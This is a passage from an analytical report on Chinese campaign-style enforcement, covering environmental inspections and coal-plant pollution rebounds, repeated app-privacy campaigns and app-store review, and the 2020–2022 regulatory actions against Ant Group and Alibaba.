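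The 2019 version uses this pattern to infer why plants had polluted. If managers hadn't known how to reduce pollution, the inspections would have taught them, and pollution would have stayed low. It came back, so the managers evidently knew what to do but had too little reason to do it once the inspectors were gone. In this account, residual deterrence comes from managers' uncertainty after a visit about whether the local authorities have really become stricter. As weeks pass without a penalty, managers conclude that the authorities haven't.

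Some managers reached this conclusion sooner than others. State-owned plants that answer to the national or provincial government polluted as little as other plants during the inspections, but their pollution rose faster in roughly the first three months afterwards. Plants that answer to the city government kept their pollution down for longer. By the end of the study period, all of them had returned to their old levels.

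The likely reason is that a city's environmental bureau has trouble punishing a company that outranks the city. In 2019, a Chinese news report described officials in Hunan province as afraid to act against companies owned by the central government. Plants under higher governments also tend to be bigger, but size alone did not explain the difference.

Among the higher-ranking plants, those with scrubbers reverted fastest, while those without scrubbers stayed cleaner. A plant with a scrubber can go back to polluting by switching it off, and the sulfur dioxide it then emits is invisible. Regulators may also have taken a scrubber as evidence that the plant was clean.

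Public complaints made little lasting difference. People were no more likely to complain about the dirtiest plants than about others. Plants that received complaints cleaned up more during the inspection than other plants did, but then returned to their old pollution levels faster.

The central government could have noticed all of this, since it received the monitoring data automatically. Karplus and Wu suggest several reasons it might have run the inspections anyway. It may have wanted information about local problems, or wanted to show effort and shift the blame for bad air onto local governments. It may also have been serious about cleaning up but reluctant to keep overriding local authorities. Karplus and Wu can't distinguish between these motives with their data.

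### Other evidence on the first round

Studies of the same inspections have produced some contradictory results. *Does the “Miracle Drug” of Environmental Governance Really Improve Air Quality?* found that the inspections reduced particles and carbon monoxide but had no significant effect on sulfur dioxide. Feng, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Campaign-style governance of air pollution in China?*, found a lasting improvement in air quality, mainly for coarse particles and sulfur dioxide. Studies have therefore variously found no effect, a temporary effect and a lasting effect on sulfur dioxide.

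Part of the explanation may be that the other two studies looked at general air quality, which also depends on household heating and small factories, while Karplus and Wu used stations near coal plants. Their result deserves more weight than the others on how firms respond, because they also identified what the plants did to cut pollution and which plants stopped doing it, but less weight on China's overall air quality.

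Temporary effects also occur outside the inspections. Before important international events, Chinese authorities often order factories to cut production so that visitors will see blue skies. *Combined short-term and long-term emission controls improve air quality sustainably in China* (Wen, Ma and colleagues, 2024) found that such measures sharply reduced fine particles, but that pollution then rebounded. The rebound is expected, because the cuts are meant to end after the event.

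Campaigns against straw burning are a counterexample. Chinese farmers have long burned straw in the fields after the harvest, and several provinces ran campaigns to stop them. Wang, Wang and Yin (2022), in *Can campaign-style enforcement work*, combined statistics with interviews and found that the campaigns reduced burning. They also found evidence against the usual criticism that campaigns have no long-term effect. Burning straw is very different from running a power plant with its scrubber off, because everyone can see the smoke and a farmer who has found another way to dispose of straw may have little reason to go back to burning it.

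### Whether repetition makes compliance last

When the first inspections began, firms didn't know whether there would be more. The government did not announce until December 2017 that it would repeat them every few years. Karplus and Wu acknowledge that expecting repeat inspections could change how firms respond, because a plant that might otherwise just switch on its scrubber for a month has more reason to find a permanent solution if it expects inspectors to keep coming back.

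Shen, Wang and Zhang argue in *Regularized campaigns as a new institution for effective governance* that repetition made a difference. Firms don't know when the next wave of a regularized campaign will come, so the threat of it is supposed to keep them compliant between waves.

Their data come from the smokestack devices and cover six heavily polluting industries from 2014 to 2018, with 16,870 yearly observations of firms. They counted how often each firm exceeded the legal limits, and measured its influence over local regulators by its share of the city's industrial output. A factory that would be one of many in a big city may be too important to punish in a small one, so they compared firms in the same province that produced the same amount but had different shares of their city's output.

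Before the inspections, influential firms broke the limits more often. Each additional percentage point in a firm's share of its city's output was associated with about 7% more violations. (The study's text gives 0.07%, but this seems to be a slip, since the regression measures violations on a roughly logarithmic scale and output shares in percentage points.) This association was stronger in cities where a few firms dominated, and where the local party secretary had been in office for no more than two years. By 2018, between the first and second rounds of inspections, influential firms no longer broke the limits significantly more often than others.

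This does not refute Karplus and Wu, because the two studies measure different things. Shen and colleagues measured the gap between influential firms and the rest, which can close without any reduction in pollution. Suppose an influential firm used to exceed the limits 120 times a year and a minor firm 80 times. If each now exceeds them 100 times, the gap is gone but the total is the same. Shen and colleagues also adjusted for each firm's type of ownership in each year, which largely removes the difference between state-owned and other firms that matters in the coal-plant results. A plant could also return to its earlier level of pollution without exceeding the legal limit.

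The evidence that repetition caused the improvement is also fairly weak. The data end in 2018, and the second round ran from 2019 to 2022, so Shen and colleagues observed firms that had been told to expect further rounds but had not yet gone through one. Inspectors also returned in 2018 to check whether local governments had fixed the problems from the first round, so that year was not entirely free of inspections. Every province had been inspected by then, which left no uninspected group for comparison. During the same years, the anti-corruption campaign was making it riskier for local officials to protect favored companies, which could also have closed the gap.

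Still, equal treatment of influential firms is an achievement if it lasts, and the Laoganma case shows how far local protection can go. The inspections may have fixed the problem of local protection while doing little about the temptation to switch off a scrubber, which influential and minor firms both face.

### Whose authority remains after the campaign

The environment ministry also summons local leaders whose cities perform badly, as it did with the mayor of Linyi in February 2015. Dong, Ran and colleagues studied these summonses for the years 2014–2016 in *Recentralization and the long-lasting effect of campaign-style enforcement* (2024). They found that the effect of a summons could last beyond the short term when the central government held both formal authority (the right to make a decision) and real authority (effective control over what happens). The effect was also stronger where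 local officials were older, better educated or longer in office.

The coal plants that answered to higher governments were the first to revert, even though the central government has plenty of authority over the companies it owns. This is consistent with the earlier result, given who was still watching after the inspectors left. The central government was no longer paying close attention, and the city government, which was still present, had no power over these plants. Plants under the city's authority still had a regulator nearby that could punish them, and they stayed clean for longer.

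Evidence from an anti-corruption campaign supports the same conclusion. *Did Scrubbing the Government Clean Up the Air?*, by Karplus, Zhang and Almond, examines local coal plants when investigators targeted a city's mayor. Sulfur dioxide fell substantially at private plants but not at state-controlled ones. Private plants have weaker political connections, so a mayor's downfall probably matters more to them.

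The government seems to have drawn a similar lesson. In the second round it directly inspected two centrally owned companies, China Minmetals and China National Chemical Corporation, instead of only the places where such companies operate. Under the current regulations, centrally owned companies with a large environmental impact are one of four kinds of inspection target (Xinhua, 2025).

State-owned firms were still breaking pollution rules after two full rounds of inspections, though. In February 2023, the environment minister made a surprise two-day tour of Henan. South China Morning Post's *China’s environment chief names and shames state-owned pollution cheats in snap inspection* (2023) reported that several energy and steel companies, all state-owned, were caught breaking the rules. A single tour can't show whether violations had become rarer.

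### From campaign to standing institution

The inspections are now a permanent part of China's system of government. Xinhua's *China rolls out new regulations on eco-environmental protection inspections* (2025) reports that the central teams had completed three batches of a third round by May 2025, and that the party and the government issued new regulations that month to replace the 2019 version. Provinces run their own inspections as an extension of the central ones. According to China Daily's *New guideline bolsters green inspections* (2025), the results will count in officials' performance evaluations, which should give them a reason to care about pollution after the inspectors leave.

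It is uncertain whether they will care enough. In June 2025 inspectors criticized Wuhai, a coal-mining city in Inner Mongolia, for falling short of a 2020 plan. The plan required the city's coking companies, which turn coal into fuel for steelmaking, to cut their emissions drastically or switch to cleaner technology by the end of 2023. Inspectors had already visited Inner Mongolia in the first batch of provinces after the Hebei trial in 2016.

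The best recent evidence on lasting change concerns investment. *Campaign-style enforcement and corporate environmental governance* (Dong, Huang and Li, 2025) studied companies listed on China's stock exchanges from 2012 to 2019. After an inspection, heavily polluting companies increased their spending on measures such as wastewater treatment and exhaust gas cleaning equipment, compared with companies in cleaner industries. The increase was smaller where business and local government had close ties. Local governments achieved the higher spending mainly through punishment rather than subsidies.

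The finding is more encouraging than the coal-plant results because a company can't undo this kind of investment as easily as it can switch off a machine. But investment figures don't show how often the equipment runs. Most of the coal plants had bought their scrubbers before the inspectors arrived, and many evidently weren't using them properly. The study also left out companies that reported no environmental investment in any year, so it can't be used to work out how many companies ignored the inspections altogether.

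Better use of the sensors might achieve more than either campaigns or new equipment. J-PAL's *Environmental inspections for pollution regulation enforcement in China* describes a project with 297 firms that gives inspectors hourly emissions data and examines whether this changes which firms they inspect and pollution levels. If it works, inspectors could notice within days, at any time of year, that a plant has switched off its scrubber.

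### When compliance brings no safety

Firms may also be punished even when they comply, a problem that Van der Kamp studied. She interviewed 35 business representatives across China between 2015 and 2021, and studied Guangdong and Jiangsu provinces in more detail.

The businesses objected to what van der Kamp calls two-track enforcement, in which a company would invest in cleaner production to satisfy the regular inspectors and then be shut down by a campaign anyway. They were used to campaigns and didn't object to them as such, and many of the cleaner companies welcomed stricter routine enforcement.

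The owner of a recycling factory in southern China described how this worked. The factory was profitable, had bought pollution-control equipment, and survived a campaign that closed many of its competitors. The government then began ordering it to stop production, first for ten days, then for a week every month, and eventually for two days out of three. The factory lost orders and struggled to pay for running the equipment, so the campaign was making it harder to comply. The owner was thinking about moving to Southeast Asia.

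Chemical companies in Jiangsu had a similar experience in the late 2010s. Every few months, officials stopped production across whole areas to reduce ozone in summer or smog in winter, or to clear the sky for a political event. Foreign companies complained through the European Chamber of Commerce that officials made no exception for firms with high environmental standards. They also pointed out that shutting down a furnace suddenly forces a plant to burn off a lot of gas. Obeying the campaign could therefore cause extra pollution, for which the regular inspectors might fine the company.

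After a deadly explosion at a Jiangsu chemical plant in 2019, provincial officials moved chemical factories into industrial parks and threatened to close an entire park if one factory committed a major violation. One park advertised that it had closed 35 factories for pollution in recent years. This was meant to reassure new tenants, since a company could now be closed for another factory's violation as well as its own.

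The people interviewed had an obvious interest in complaining about regulation. To see whether the pattern was more general, van der Kamp and her research team went through the yearbooks of 283 cities for 2009–2017. They counted inspections, fines, other penalties and factory closures, and separated campaign enforcement from routine enforcement. They left out the central inspections, so the figures cover only what local officials did on their own initiative.

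All four kinds of campaign activity rose after 2015, with a sharp jump in 2016–2017. Routine enforcement rose to similar levels. In seven of the nine years, at least a fifth of the cities used both campaigns and routine enforcement, and cities that did more of one generally did more of the other.

The last finding is weaker than it looks, because a large industrial city will have more inspections of every kind than a small one. The yearbooks also don't show whether campaigns and routine enforcement reached the same companies, so the argument still relies on the interviews for that. But if campaigns were only a stopgap, one would expect local governments to replace them with routine enforcement, and the figures make it unlikely that they were doing so.

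Two-track enforcement limits how much repeating campaigns can achieve. Like the hypothetical firm, firms have no reason to comply if a campaign will hit everyone equally, and repeating such a campaign makes every investment riskier, including investment in pollution control. The central inspections had an advantage over the blanket shutdowns in Jiangsu because their teams at least tried to establish which firms were breaking the rules.

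### From power plants to software

Software firms face many of the same incentives as the coal plants, but whether their compliance outlasts a campaign will probably depend on the kind of violation. A scrubber costs money every hour it runs, so the plants had a constant reason to switch it off. An app developer who stops collecting personal data for advertising also loses income every month and can easily resume collection in a later update, so this kind of compliance would probably fade. But a developer who has added a clear privacy notice or a working button for deleting an account has already paid most of the cost, and has much less to gain by removing it.

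The findings about rank matter less for software, because most large Chinese platforms are private companies that the CAC can deal with directly. A software firm that complies is also usually safer than a chemical plant in Jiangsu, unless the campaign's orders are too vague for the firm to tell what counts as complying.

The biggest difference between regulating pollution and regulating technology is in what regulators can measure. They can download an app and test which data it sends, before a campaign or a year after it. But they have no equivalent of an air-quality station for what a company does on its own servers, such as how it uses the data it collects or how its algorithm ranks videos, so they depend largely on what the company tells them.

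Unlike the early pollution studies, research on mobile apps can draw on repeated campaigns. Chinese regulators ran four privacy campaigns against apps in just over four years, according to *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (2025), so researchers could observe how developers behaved after several rounds instead of only after the first.

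## Repeated campaigns on privacy in mobile apps, 2019–2023

The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) launched the four app campaigns in October 2019, the summer of 2020, July 2021 and February 2023. Earlier, in January 2019, MIIT and three other agencies had announced a joint campaign against apps that collected personal data illegally. By July their working group had drawn up a list of 30 offenders. According to DigiChina's *Chinese Interagency Group Calls Out Apps for Illegally Collecting User Data* (2019), the group accused ten of them, including the Bank of China's banking app, of having no privacy policy. The companies had 30 days to fix the problems.

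The joint campaign also produced a rulebook, the Cyberspace Administration of China's *Determination Rules on Acts of Collecting and Using Personal Information* (2019). The four agencies issued it as a reference for deciding when an app breaks the law, and for companies that want to check their own compliance. It isn't legally binding, but according to *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance*, developers and reviewers came to treat it as the standard.

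### How the campaigns grew

The first campaign by the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) was supposed to end on December 20, 2019. MIIT (2019) reported that operators had corrected more than 8,000 apps during the self-inspection stage. On December 19 it publicly named 41 apps, including Tencent's messaging service QQ, and set a deadline of December 31, after the campaign's planned end (Liao, 2019, *China Orders Tencent's QQ, 40 Other Apps to Stop Abusing User Rights*). In January it named 15 more, including the coffee chain Luckin's app (Sun, 2020, *Ministry warns 15 apps of store removal over violations*). *给APP运营者支招*, a guide for app companies by the law firm Guantao, describes the naming as still under way at the end of August 2020, after the second campaign had begun.

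The ministry's notice for that campaign, *工业和信息化部纵深推进APP侵犯用户权益专项整治行动* (2020), is dated July 22, although researchers usually date the campaign to August. The campaign ran until December 10, with a target of testing 400,000 mainstream apps. The list of problems grew from eight to ten and now covered software development kits (SDKs), which are ready-made code from other companies that developers build into their apps, for example to show a map. The ministry also wanted to start using a national platform for managing app tests by the end of August.

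The third campaign was much broader. Caixin's *Ministry Launches Six-Month Campaign to Clean Up Internet Platforms* (2021) reported that it covered eight areas and 22 scenarios. Some of these concerned privacy, such as giving data to third parties without the user's consent, but others concerned misleading pop-ups or the blocking of links to rivals. Within days the ministry also ordered 25 large companies to inspect themselves, according to Bloomberg's *China Orders 25 Tech Giants to Fix Raft of Problems* (2021). Beijing was cracking down on platform companies at the time, and privacy was one of several complaints against them.

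Xinhua's *China releases measures to regulate internet applications* (2023) describes the 26 measures in the February 2023 notice, which cover matters such as installing and removing apps and protecting personal information. They read more like permanent service rules than a temporary enforcement campaign. The main reason to count the notice as a fourth campaign is that the ministry used it to extend the demands of the first three.

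### One app from selection to removal

For *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance*, Tao Jing and colleagues interviewed 18 engineers about what would happen to a food-delivery app with tens of millions of users that collected their location before they had agreed to anything. Every month or two, government agencies pick a new group of apps from the major stores, usually favoring those with many users. A government-affiliated institute or a private testing company then examines each app.

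Under the 2020 notice, the ministry first orders the company to correct the problem within five working days. If the company doesn't fix it properly, the ministry can publicly name the app, have app stores remove it, and impose a formal penalty. If the same app keeps failing in different versions, the ministry publicly names it and takes further measures.

The engineers described a harsher sequence, in which the ministry names the app first and sends the test report to the app stores. The stores pass the report on to the company, which then typically has five working days. Practice may have become stricter after 2020, or the engineers may mostly have remembered the cases that appeared in a public bulletin.

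Five days gives a large company little time to respond. One engineer said that the legal team first has to confirm what the report means, the security team checks the finding, and the legal team then decides whether the offending feature is necessary. If nobody can reproduce the problem, the company has to ask the store to reproduce it. If the fault is in an SDK, the company needs a fix from the SDK's supplier, which may not reply. The company then submits a new version for a second test. If that version also fails, the agencies tell the stores to remove the app.

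Removal from app stores is the threat that matters most. In 2021 stores removed a voice-typing app made by iFlytek, a Chinese AI company, after the CAC found that it had collected unnecessary data and missed its deadline. iFlytek's share price fell, and the law firm Garrigues reported a widespread belief that the removal caused the fall. Fines have mattered less. In the 2019 joint campaign, the police fined the operators of 10 apps, warned those of 63, and had 100 apps taken down for correction, according to Guantao.

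### App stores and private testers

The ministry could not test every app itself, with about 2.58 million on the market in early 2023, so it made app stores responsible for much of the work. In the 2019 campaign, stores had to check their existing apps. In 2020 the ministry also targeted the stores themselves for offenses such as not examining new apps strictly or accepting false contact details from developers. By late 2023 it had set up a system for rating stores and was pressing them to review apps before listing them and to keep checking them afterwards. The ministry's third-quarter bulletin, *关于2023年第三季度电信服务质量的通告* (2023), calls this the stores' "gatekeeper" responsibility.

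The CAC took the same approach in December 2022, when it announced a separate campaign against scams, pornography and other problems in the app market and made app platforms responsible for much of the cleanup (Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, 2022).

A developer therefore faces review by both the ministry and the app stores. The ministry's testers may never select a small app, but every store that carries it will examine it first. China has many competing Android stores because Google doesn't operate its own there, so one developer may have to satisfy five or more reviewers.

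The reviewers often disagree. Eight of the 18 engineers had received inconsistent reports on the same app from different stores. Each store writes its own test specifications from the government's rules and updates its tools on its own schedule. One engineer said that some stores outsource reviews to more than ten testing companies. Reports from OPPO and Vivo (two phone makers that run app stores) show which piece of code caused a problem, while Xiaomi's reports give only the type of violation, so the developer has to search for the code. Two engineers couldn't reproduce violations that a store had reported, apparently because the store had used a different model of phone.

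Automated tests also focus on data that is easy to detect. A phone's identification number always comes from the same few system functions, which a tool can monitor. A family member's name or a passport number could appear anywhere in an app. The stores' tools hardly look for such data, even though one engineer considered it far more sensitive. Popular apps also get manual checks, according to the engineers, so a little-known app can pass with problems a person would have found.

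App companies pay private testing companies to check their apps before submission and help fix problems, and the ministry uses such companies for its own tests. This arrangement spreads knowledge of the rules quickly, but it also gives the testing industry a financial interest in rules that are strict and hard to understand. Jing and colleagues report no evidence that testers have abused their position.

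### What the engineers thought of the campaigns

Five engineers complained that an app could pass review and soon afterwards fail because a store had changed its specifications. One recalled that Bluetooth information did not count as personal data at first, but did within a month. Factories in the pollution cases knew the emission limit, even if a campaign might shut them down anyway, whereas app developers who are trying to comply may not know what the requirements will be next month. A compliant app can also break the rules again when its own company adds a new feature.

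Inside the companies, much of the pressure fell on engineers. Several had to study the law on their own, including one at a company with more than 5,000 employees. When an app failed, the company might cut the engineer's pay or bonus, even if the violation came from the business model or a manager's design decision. An engineer who builds an app for a client may also have to persuade the client to give up a feature it has paid for.

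Companies adapted in fairly sensible ways. Larger ones began testing their apps internally before submitting them, and two invited officials to explain the requirements. Engineers from different companies compared notes in WeChat groups, which could be the main source of practical advice for small firms. Some companies began to consider privacy when they designed a feature. This is probably the most valuable change, because it doesn't depend on guessing what the next test will cover.

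Six engineers thought the campaigns had reduced the number of apps that invade privacy. One had earlier worked on a flashlight app that accessed people's calendars and signed them up for charges they had not authorized. Others said that SDK companies had become more willing to fix their code once the government began testing SDKs directly. However, six engineers worried that such apps can escape the reviews, for example when people get them outside the official stores. One of the six said that some apps behave differently under review than in ordinary use.

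These are the impressions of 18 engineers, most of whom Jing and colleagues found through WeChat groups about privacy compliance. They probably take privacy more seriously than the average developer, and they could only guess at how stores work internally. They criticized the stores, the testers and their own employers, but never the central government, which had ordered the campaigns. Jing and colleagues think the engineers may have censored themselves. The study received support from Ant Group, which runs one of China's biggest apps. The complaints about inconsistent reports are more convincing than the praise because they are specific and come from companies of very different sizes.

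### What the totals leave out

By June 2022 the ministry had reviewed more than 3.22 million apps, and stores had removed at least 3,000 of them, or about one in a thousand. The number reviewed is larger than the number of apps on the market eight months later, so it must include repeat tests, apps that had since disappeared, or both.

Neither figure measures how common violations were. Suppose testers examine 100,000 apps and flag 5,000. If the test catches every app that breaks the rules, the true rate is 5%, but if it misses half of those apps, the true rate is 10%. If the testers flag only 2,500 apps the next year, developers may have improved, or they may have learned what the testers check, or the testers may have picked different apps. The number of removals is even harder to interpret, because it leaves out every company that fixed its app in time.

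These rates can vary widely. From April to August 2026, officials tested more than 20,000 apps and SDKs and had over 4,000 of them corrected, or about one in five, according to 新华网's *2026年个人信息保护系列专项行动取得阶段性成效* (2026). In October 2020, the ministry had told about 1,100 companies to make changes after inspecting 320,000 apps, or roughly one company for every 300 apps. Officials in 2026 probably tested more thoroughly, applied stricter rules or concentrated on apps they already suspected, since Chinese apps are unlikely to have become that much worse in six years.

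### Whether the apps changed

A better approach is to examine the apps themselves at different times. *Before and after China's new Data Laws* (Kollnig, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares two versions of each of 634 Chinese iPhone apps, one from around the beginning of 2020 and one from October 2021. It checks whether each version asked for consent when it first opened and which tracking companies it contacted before the user had done anything.

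The share of apps that asked for consent rose from 21.8% to 45.4%. The true share is probably higher, because 28% of the later versions opened with a login screen and may have asked for consent elsewhere. Tracking changed much less. Before the user did anything, the average app contacted 3.7 tracking addresses in the earlier version and 3.4 in the later one. The median number of tracking libraries (code that can send data to other companies) per app rose from four to five.

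Developers added a one-time consent screen more readily than they gave up advertising income, as one would expect from the costs. But the consent was often not very meaningful. About three quarters of the apps that asked for it offered only yes or no, and usually closed if the user refused.

It is impossible to tell from this study how much of the change came from the campaigns. Kollnig and colleagues wanted to know what had happened since China's new data laws, chiefly the Personal Information Protection Law, and they point out that their comparison can't show that the laws caused it. Several other things happened between the two versions:

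- MIIT ran its whole second campaign and began the third.
- In March 2021 four agencies issued rules on which data common types of apps really need.
- In April 2021 Apple restricted apps' access to the identifiers used for tracking.
- In August 2021 the legislature passed the Personal Information Protection Law.

All of this affected Chinese iPhone apps at around the same time, so this study, unlike the coal-plant study, has no unaffected group for comparison. Kollnig and colleagues also compared app versions from only two points, one "before" and one "after". They collected the early versions just as the first campaign was ending or soon afterwards, so those versions may not show what the apps were like before it.

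The law took effect on November 1, 2021, after Kollnig and colleagues had downloaded the later versions, but companies had good reason to prepare for it in advance, so the timing does not show that the campaigns caused the changes. The sample also leaves out apps that had disappeared from Apple's store by October 2021, including any that the authorities had permanently removed. A more informative study would save copies of many apps every month and compare those that the ministry selected for testing with similar ones that it did not select.

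By 2025 many privacy policies were still poor. Guo and Chen (2026), in *Privacy Policy Compliance of Mobile Sports and Health Apps in China*, scored the policies of 286 apps against 37 requirements from the Personal Information Protection Law and related guidelines. The average score was 61 out of 100. They rated 42.3% of the apps unqualified (below 60 points) and only 3.8% excellent.

Nearly all the policies stated which data the app collects (99%) and why (96%), as the ministry had been demanding since 2019. Far fewer adequately covered consent for sensitive data (29%), the storage of such data (14%) or limits on automated decisions (9%). Companies seem to have dealt first with the items that reviewers were known to check. Account deletion doesn't fit this explanation well, because it was on the ministry's first list of problems and only 61% of the policies covered it properly.

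The low grades partly reflect the scoring. Guo and Chen gave every requirement the same weight, so an app lost as many points for not explaining what happens to a dead user's data as for ignoring consent to collect health data. They also scored what companies wrote, which may differ from what the apps do. For example, an app can have a working delete button that its policy never mentions. However, Guo and Chen had to exclude 31 apps that had no privacy policy, which probably raised the overall grades. The agencies had named the Bank of China's app for the same failing six years earlier. Nobody had scored the same apps before 2019, so the study gives a useful picture of compliance in 2025 but can't show whether the campaigns improved it.

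### A permanent review system with temporary rules

The campaigns became permanent. By the time Jing and colleagues wrote, government agencies had issued 36 public bulletins, each naming dozens or hundreds of apps, and the bulletins continued long after the first three campaigns were due to end. In one month in mid-2025, five bodies published lists of 9 to 64 offending apps, according to Bird & Bird's *China Cybersecurity and Data Protection* (2025). The next monthly issue listed 162 apps and mini-programs from Shanghai alone.

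In August 2023 MIIT also announced that every app would have to register with the authorities. TechNode's *China's regulatory authority mandates approval for all mobile applications* (2023) reported that companies had until March 2024 to comply, and that officials would check compliance from April to June. The requirement controls who may offer an app rather than testing how the app handles privacy. An official explanation in the newspaper China Electronics News, *着力提升对APP监管效能 促进互联网行业高质量发展* (2023), traces the requirement to a law against telecom fraud and to China's website registration system, in place since 2000.

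The result partly resembles the regularized campaigns in environmental protection, but app review is more continuous. Years can pass between central inspections of a province, whereas app stores review each new version a developer submits. A company can't just wait out the campaign, at least if the stores' tools can detect the violation.

Campaigns have continued alongside this system. Xinhua's *China cracks down on apps for infringement of personal information* (2026) reported that the CAC, MIIT, the Ministry of Public Security and other authorities had publicly named over 1,100 apps and SDKs since April and penalized more than 400, in some cases by having stores remove them. In September they named another 82. According to ChinaTechNews' *China Flags 82 Apps Including Financial and Healthcare Platforms* (2026), the most common violation, found in 49 of them, was failing to disclose what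 embedded SDKs do with personal data. MIIT had been campaigning against undisclosed data collection by SDKs since 2020.

The review system also gives developers few ways to contest a finding. They have no right to a hearing over a correction order. If an app store rejects their app, they probably can't use the procedures for challenging officials, because the store is a private company. Jing and colleagues recommend adding safeguards for companies that receive a wrong or unfair judgment.

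Regulators have twice drafted rules that would put the system on a firmer legal basis. MIIT published one draft in April 2021, written with the Ministry of Public Security and the State Administration for Market Regulation. The draft would have turned the campaigns' main demands into general rules, including the five-day deadline and separate duties for developers, app stores, SDK companies and phone makers. It seems never to have taken effect.

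The CAC published its own draft in January 2026. *Draft proposes apps get clear consent for data usage* (Jiang, 2026) reported that apps would need separate consent for sensitive data and could not refuse service to users who declined to share data, unless the service required it. This would address the yes-or-no consent screens that Kollnig and colleagues had found in 2021. Public consultation closed on February 9, and Digital Policy Alert then listed the draft as still under consideration. There is no sign that the CAC has adopted it. When the CAC named 30 more apps on September 20, it cited the Personal Information Protection Law and other current legislation but still used the 2019 rulebook to decide what counts as a violation, according to 中国新闻网's *中央网信办通报30款App个人信息收集使用问题* (2026).

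## The platform crackdown of 2020–2022: Ant, Alibaba and Didi

The app campaigns reached thousands of developers, most of whom only had to fix problems within a few days. Between late 2020 and mid-2022, Chinese regulators also acted against a much smaller number of very large internet companies, with far heavier consequences. They stopped Ant's share offering, which would have been the world's largest, gave Alibaba the biggest antitrust fine in the country's history, and had Didi, the leading ride-hailing app, removed from app stores. Journalists usually call this period China's "tech crackdown".

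The businessman Jack Ma founded both Alibaba, an online retailer, and its affiliate Ant Group, which provides payments and other financial services. Regulators dealt with Alibaba through a formal case and a published decision, gave Ant most of its instructions in meetings, and kept part of the case against Didi secret.

### Ant and the halted share offering

Ant runs the payment app Alipay, and by 2020 it had expanded into lending, insurance and investment funds. It planned to list its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on November 5, 2020. China Daily put the expected proceeds at $34.4 billion and the company's value at about $315 billion. The record for proceeds was $29.4 billion, set by the oil company Saudi Aramco.

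Chinese regulators disagreed about Ant. The securities regulator approved the offering in about two months. The People's Bank of China, the central bank, was more worried about Ant's lending, and in September it published rules requiring companies like Ant to put their financial businesses into a holding company under the central bank's supervision.

In a speech at a finance conference in Shanghai on October 24, Ma complained that China was regulating new kinds of finance with old methods. "We cannot use the way to manage a railway station to manage an airport," he said, according to the translation in the Newcastle Herald article *Newcastle contacts watch as concerns mount for Chinese entrepreneur*.

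Nine days later, four financial regulators summoned Ma and Ant's two top executives to a regulatory interview. The regulators gave no details of the meeting, according to China Daily's *Ant Group's IPO suspended*. The same day, officials released draft restrictions on online lending. The next day, November 3, the Shanghai stock exchange suspended Ant's listing.

The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Decision to Suspend the Listing of Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2020) explains the suspension in one paragraph. The exchange cited the interview and a change in the regulatory environment for financial technology, and concluded that Ant "may no longer meet" the conditions for listing or the disclosure requirements. It named one article of the securities regulator's rules and one article of its own rules, but did not say which condition Ant might fail to meet or accuse Ant of breaking any law.

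Regulators had a reasonable case for stopping the sale, because investors who bought Ant's shares on the basis of the old prospectus could have lost a lot of money if new rules made the company much less profitable. The securities regulator gave roughly this justification on November 4, according to *Postponed Ant Group IPO a legal decision by Shanghai bourse* (Shi, 2020). However, the regulators had created the change themselves, and the lending restrictions were still only a draft, so a company could lose its listing this way even if it obeyed every rule in force.

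Ant and its underwriters then announced that they would stop the offering and return investors' money, which left Ant with little to challenge. In the Shanghai Stock Exchange's *Q&A on the Suspension of IPO by Ant Group Co., Ltd* (2021), officials described the withdrawal as the company's own decision and said they respected and supported it.

It is still unclear how much Ma's speech mattered. Zhang cites a Wall Street Journal report that Xi Jinping personally stopped the offering, and notes that many Western news organizations treated the affair as an attack on Ma. The central bank's September rules show that officials were worried about Ant before the speech. But the securities regulator had approved the offering with those rules already on the way, so the speech is the most obvious explanation for a reversal within ten days.

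### Ant's restructuring and fine

The regulators summoned Ant again on December 26. Pan Gongsheng, a deputy governor of the central bank, explained the meeting in the People's Bank of China's *PBC Deputy Governor Pan Gongsheng Answers Press Questions on Regulatory Talks* (2020). Pan accused Ant of poor corporate governance, defying compliance requirements, exploiting gaps between regulators, shutting out rivals and harming consumers. The regulators made five demands:

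- go back to focusing on payments, and compete fairly
- get a license for its credit-reporting business and protect personal data
- set up a financial holding company with enough capital
- correct its lending, insurance and wealth-management businesses
- follow the law in its securities and fund businesses

Pan started with a meeting of the Politburo, the party's second-highest decision-making body, and with the Central Economic Work Conference, where the leadership sets economic policy for the coming year. At both, leaders had just called for stronger antitrust enforcement and an end to the "disorderly" expansion of capital. Pan said that the regulators had relied on financial laws and regulations, but he didn't name any. In a routine case, officials start with the provision that a company has broken.

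After regulators interviewed it again in April 2021, Ant agreed to turn itself into a financial holding company under a plan it had drawn up with their guidance, Caixin's *Ant Group to Remake Itself to Fall in Line With Regulators* (2021) reported. Pan again took questions, and again began with party meetings, according to Caixin's *PBOC Q&A* (2021). Ant had to sell half of its lending business, which it had fully owned, to state companies and kept only 35% of its credit-scoring operations, according to a Peterson Institute for International Economics specialist in a DigiChina (2023) forum. Ma gave up control of Ant at the start of 2023.

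The formal penalty came last, on July 7, 2023, when regulators fined Ant and its subsidiaries 7.123 billion yuan, including confiscated illegal income (Hong Kong Free Press, *China's Ant Group fined almost US$1 billion*, 2023). The violations concerned corporate governance, consumer protection, banking and insurance, payments, money laundering controls and the sale of investment funds (FinTech Futures, *China imposes hefty fines on Ant Group and Tencent*). Ant accepted the penalty the same night (Fan, *Ant group accepts penalties issued against itself*, 2023) and said it had finished its corrections.

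Regulators normally establish a violation, punish it, and then make the company change. Ant spent 32 months changing its ownership and main businesses before it was fined. By the time it had a penalty to contest and the right to a hearing that came with it, Ant had already carried out the most important demands.

### Alibaba's antitrust case

Alibaba's case began on December 24, 2020, two days before Ant's second interview. Officials from SAMR, the market regulator, raided the company that day, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. They suspected Alibaba of forcing merchants to "choose one of two", meaning that merchants selling on its websites Taobao and Tmall could not also sell on a rival site.

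The rival retailer JD.com had complained to regulators about the practice in 2015 and sued Alibaba over it in 2017, alleging that it went back to 2013. SAMR had studied competition on the internet since 2019 and published draft antitrust guidelines for platforms in November 2020, but it opened its case against Alibaba only after the leadership had called for stronger enforcement.

The State Administration for Market Regulation (SAMR) issued its decision on April 10, 2021, 107 days after the raid. It first had to define the market, because a company can only dominate a particular market. Alibaba argued that sales by businesses to consumers were a separate market from sales between individuals. SAMR rejected this in 16 paragraphs, according to Pekingnology's *Beijing's anti-monopoly findings on Alibaba*. It reasoned that platforms offer both kinds of seller much the same service and can switch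 between the two by changing their own rules.

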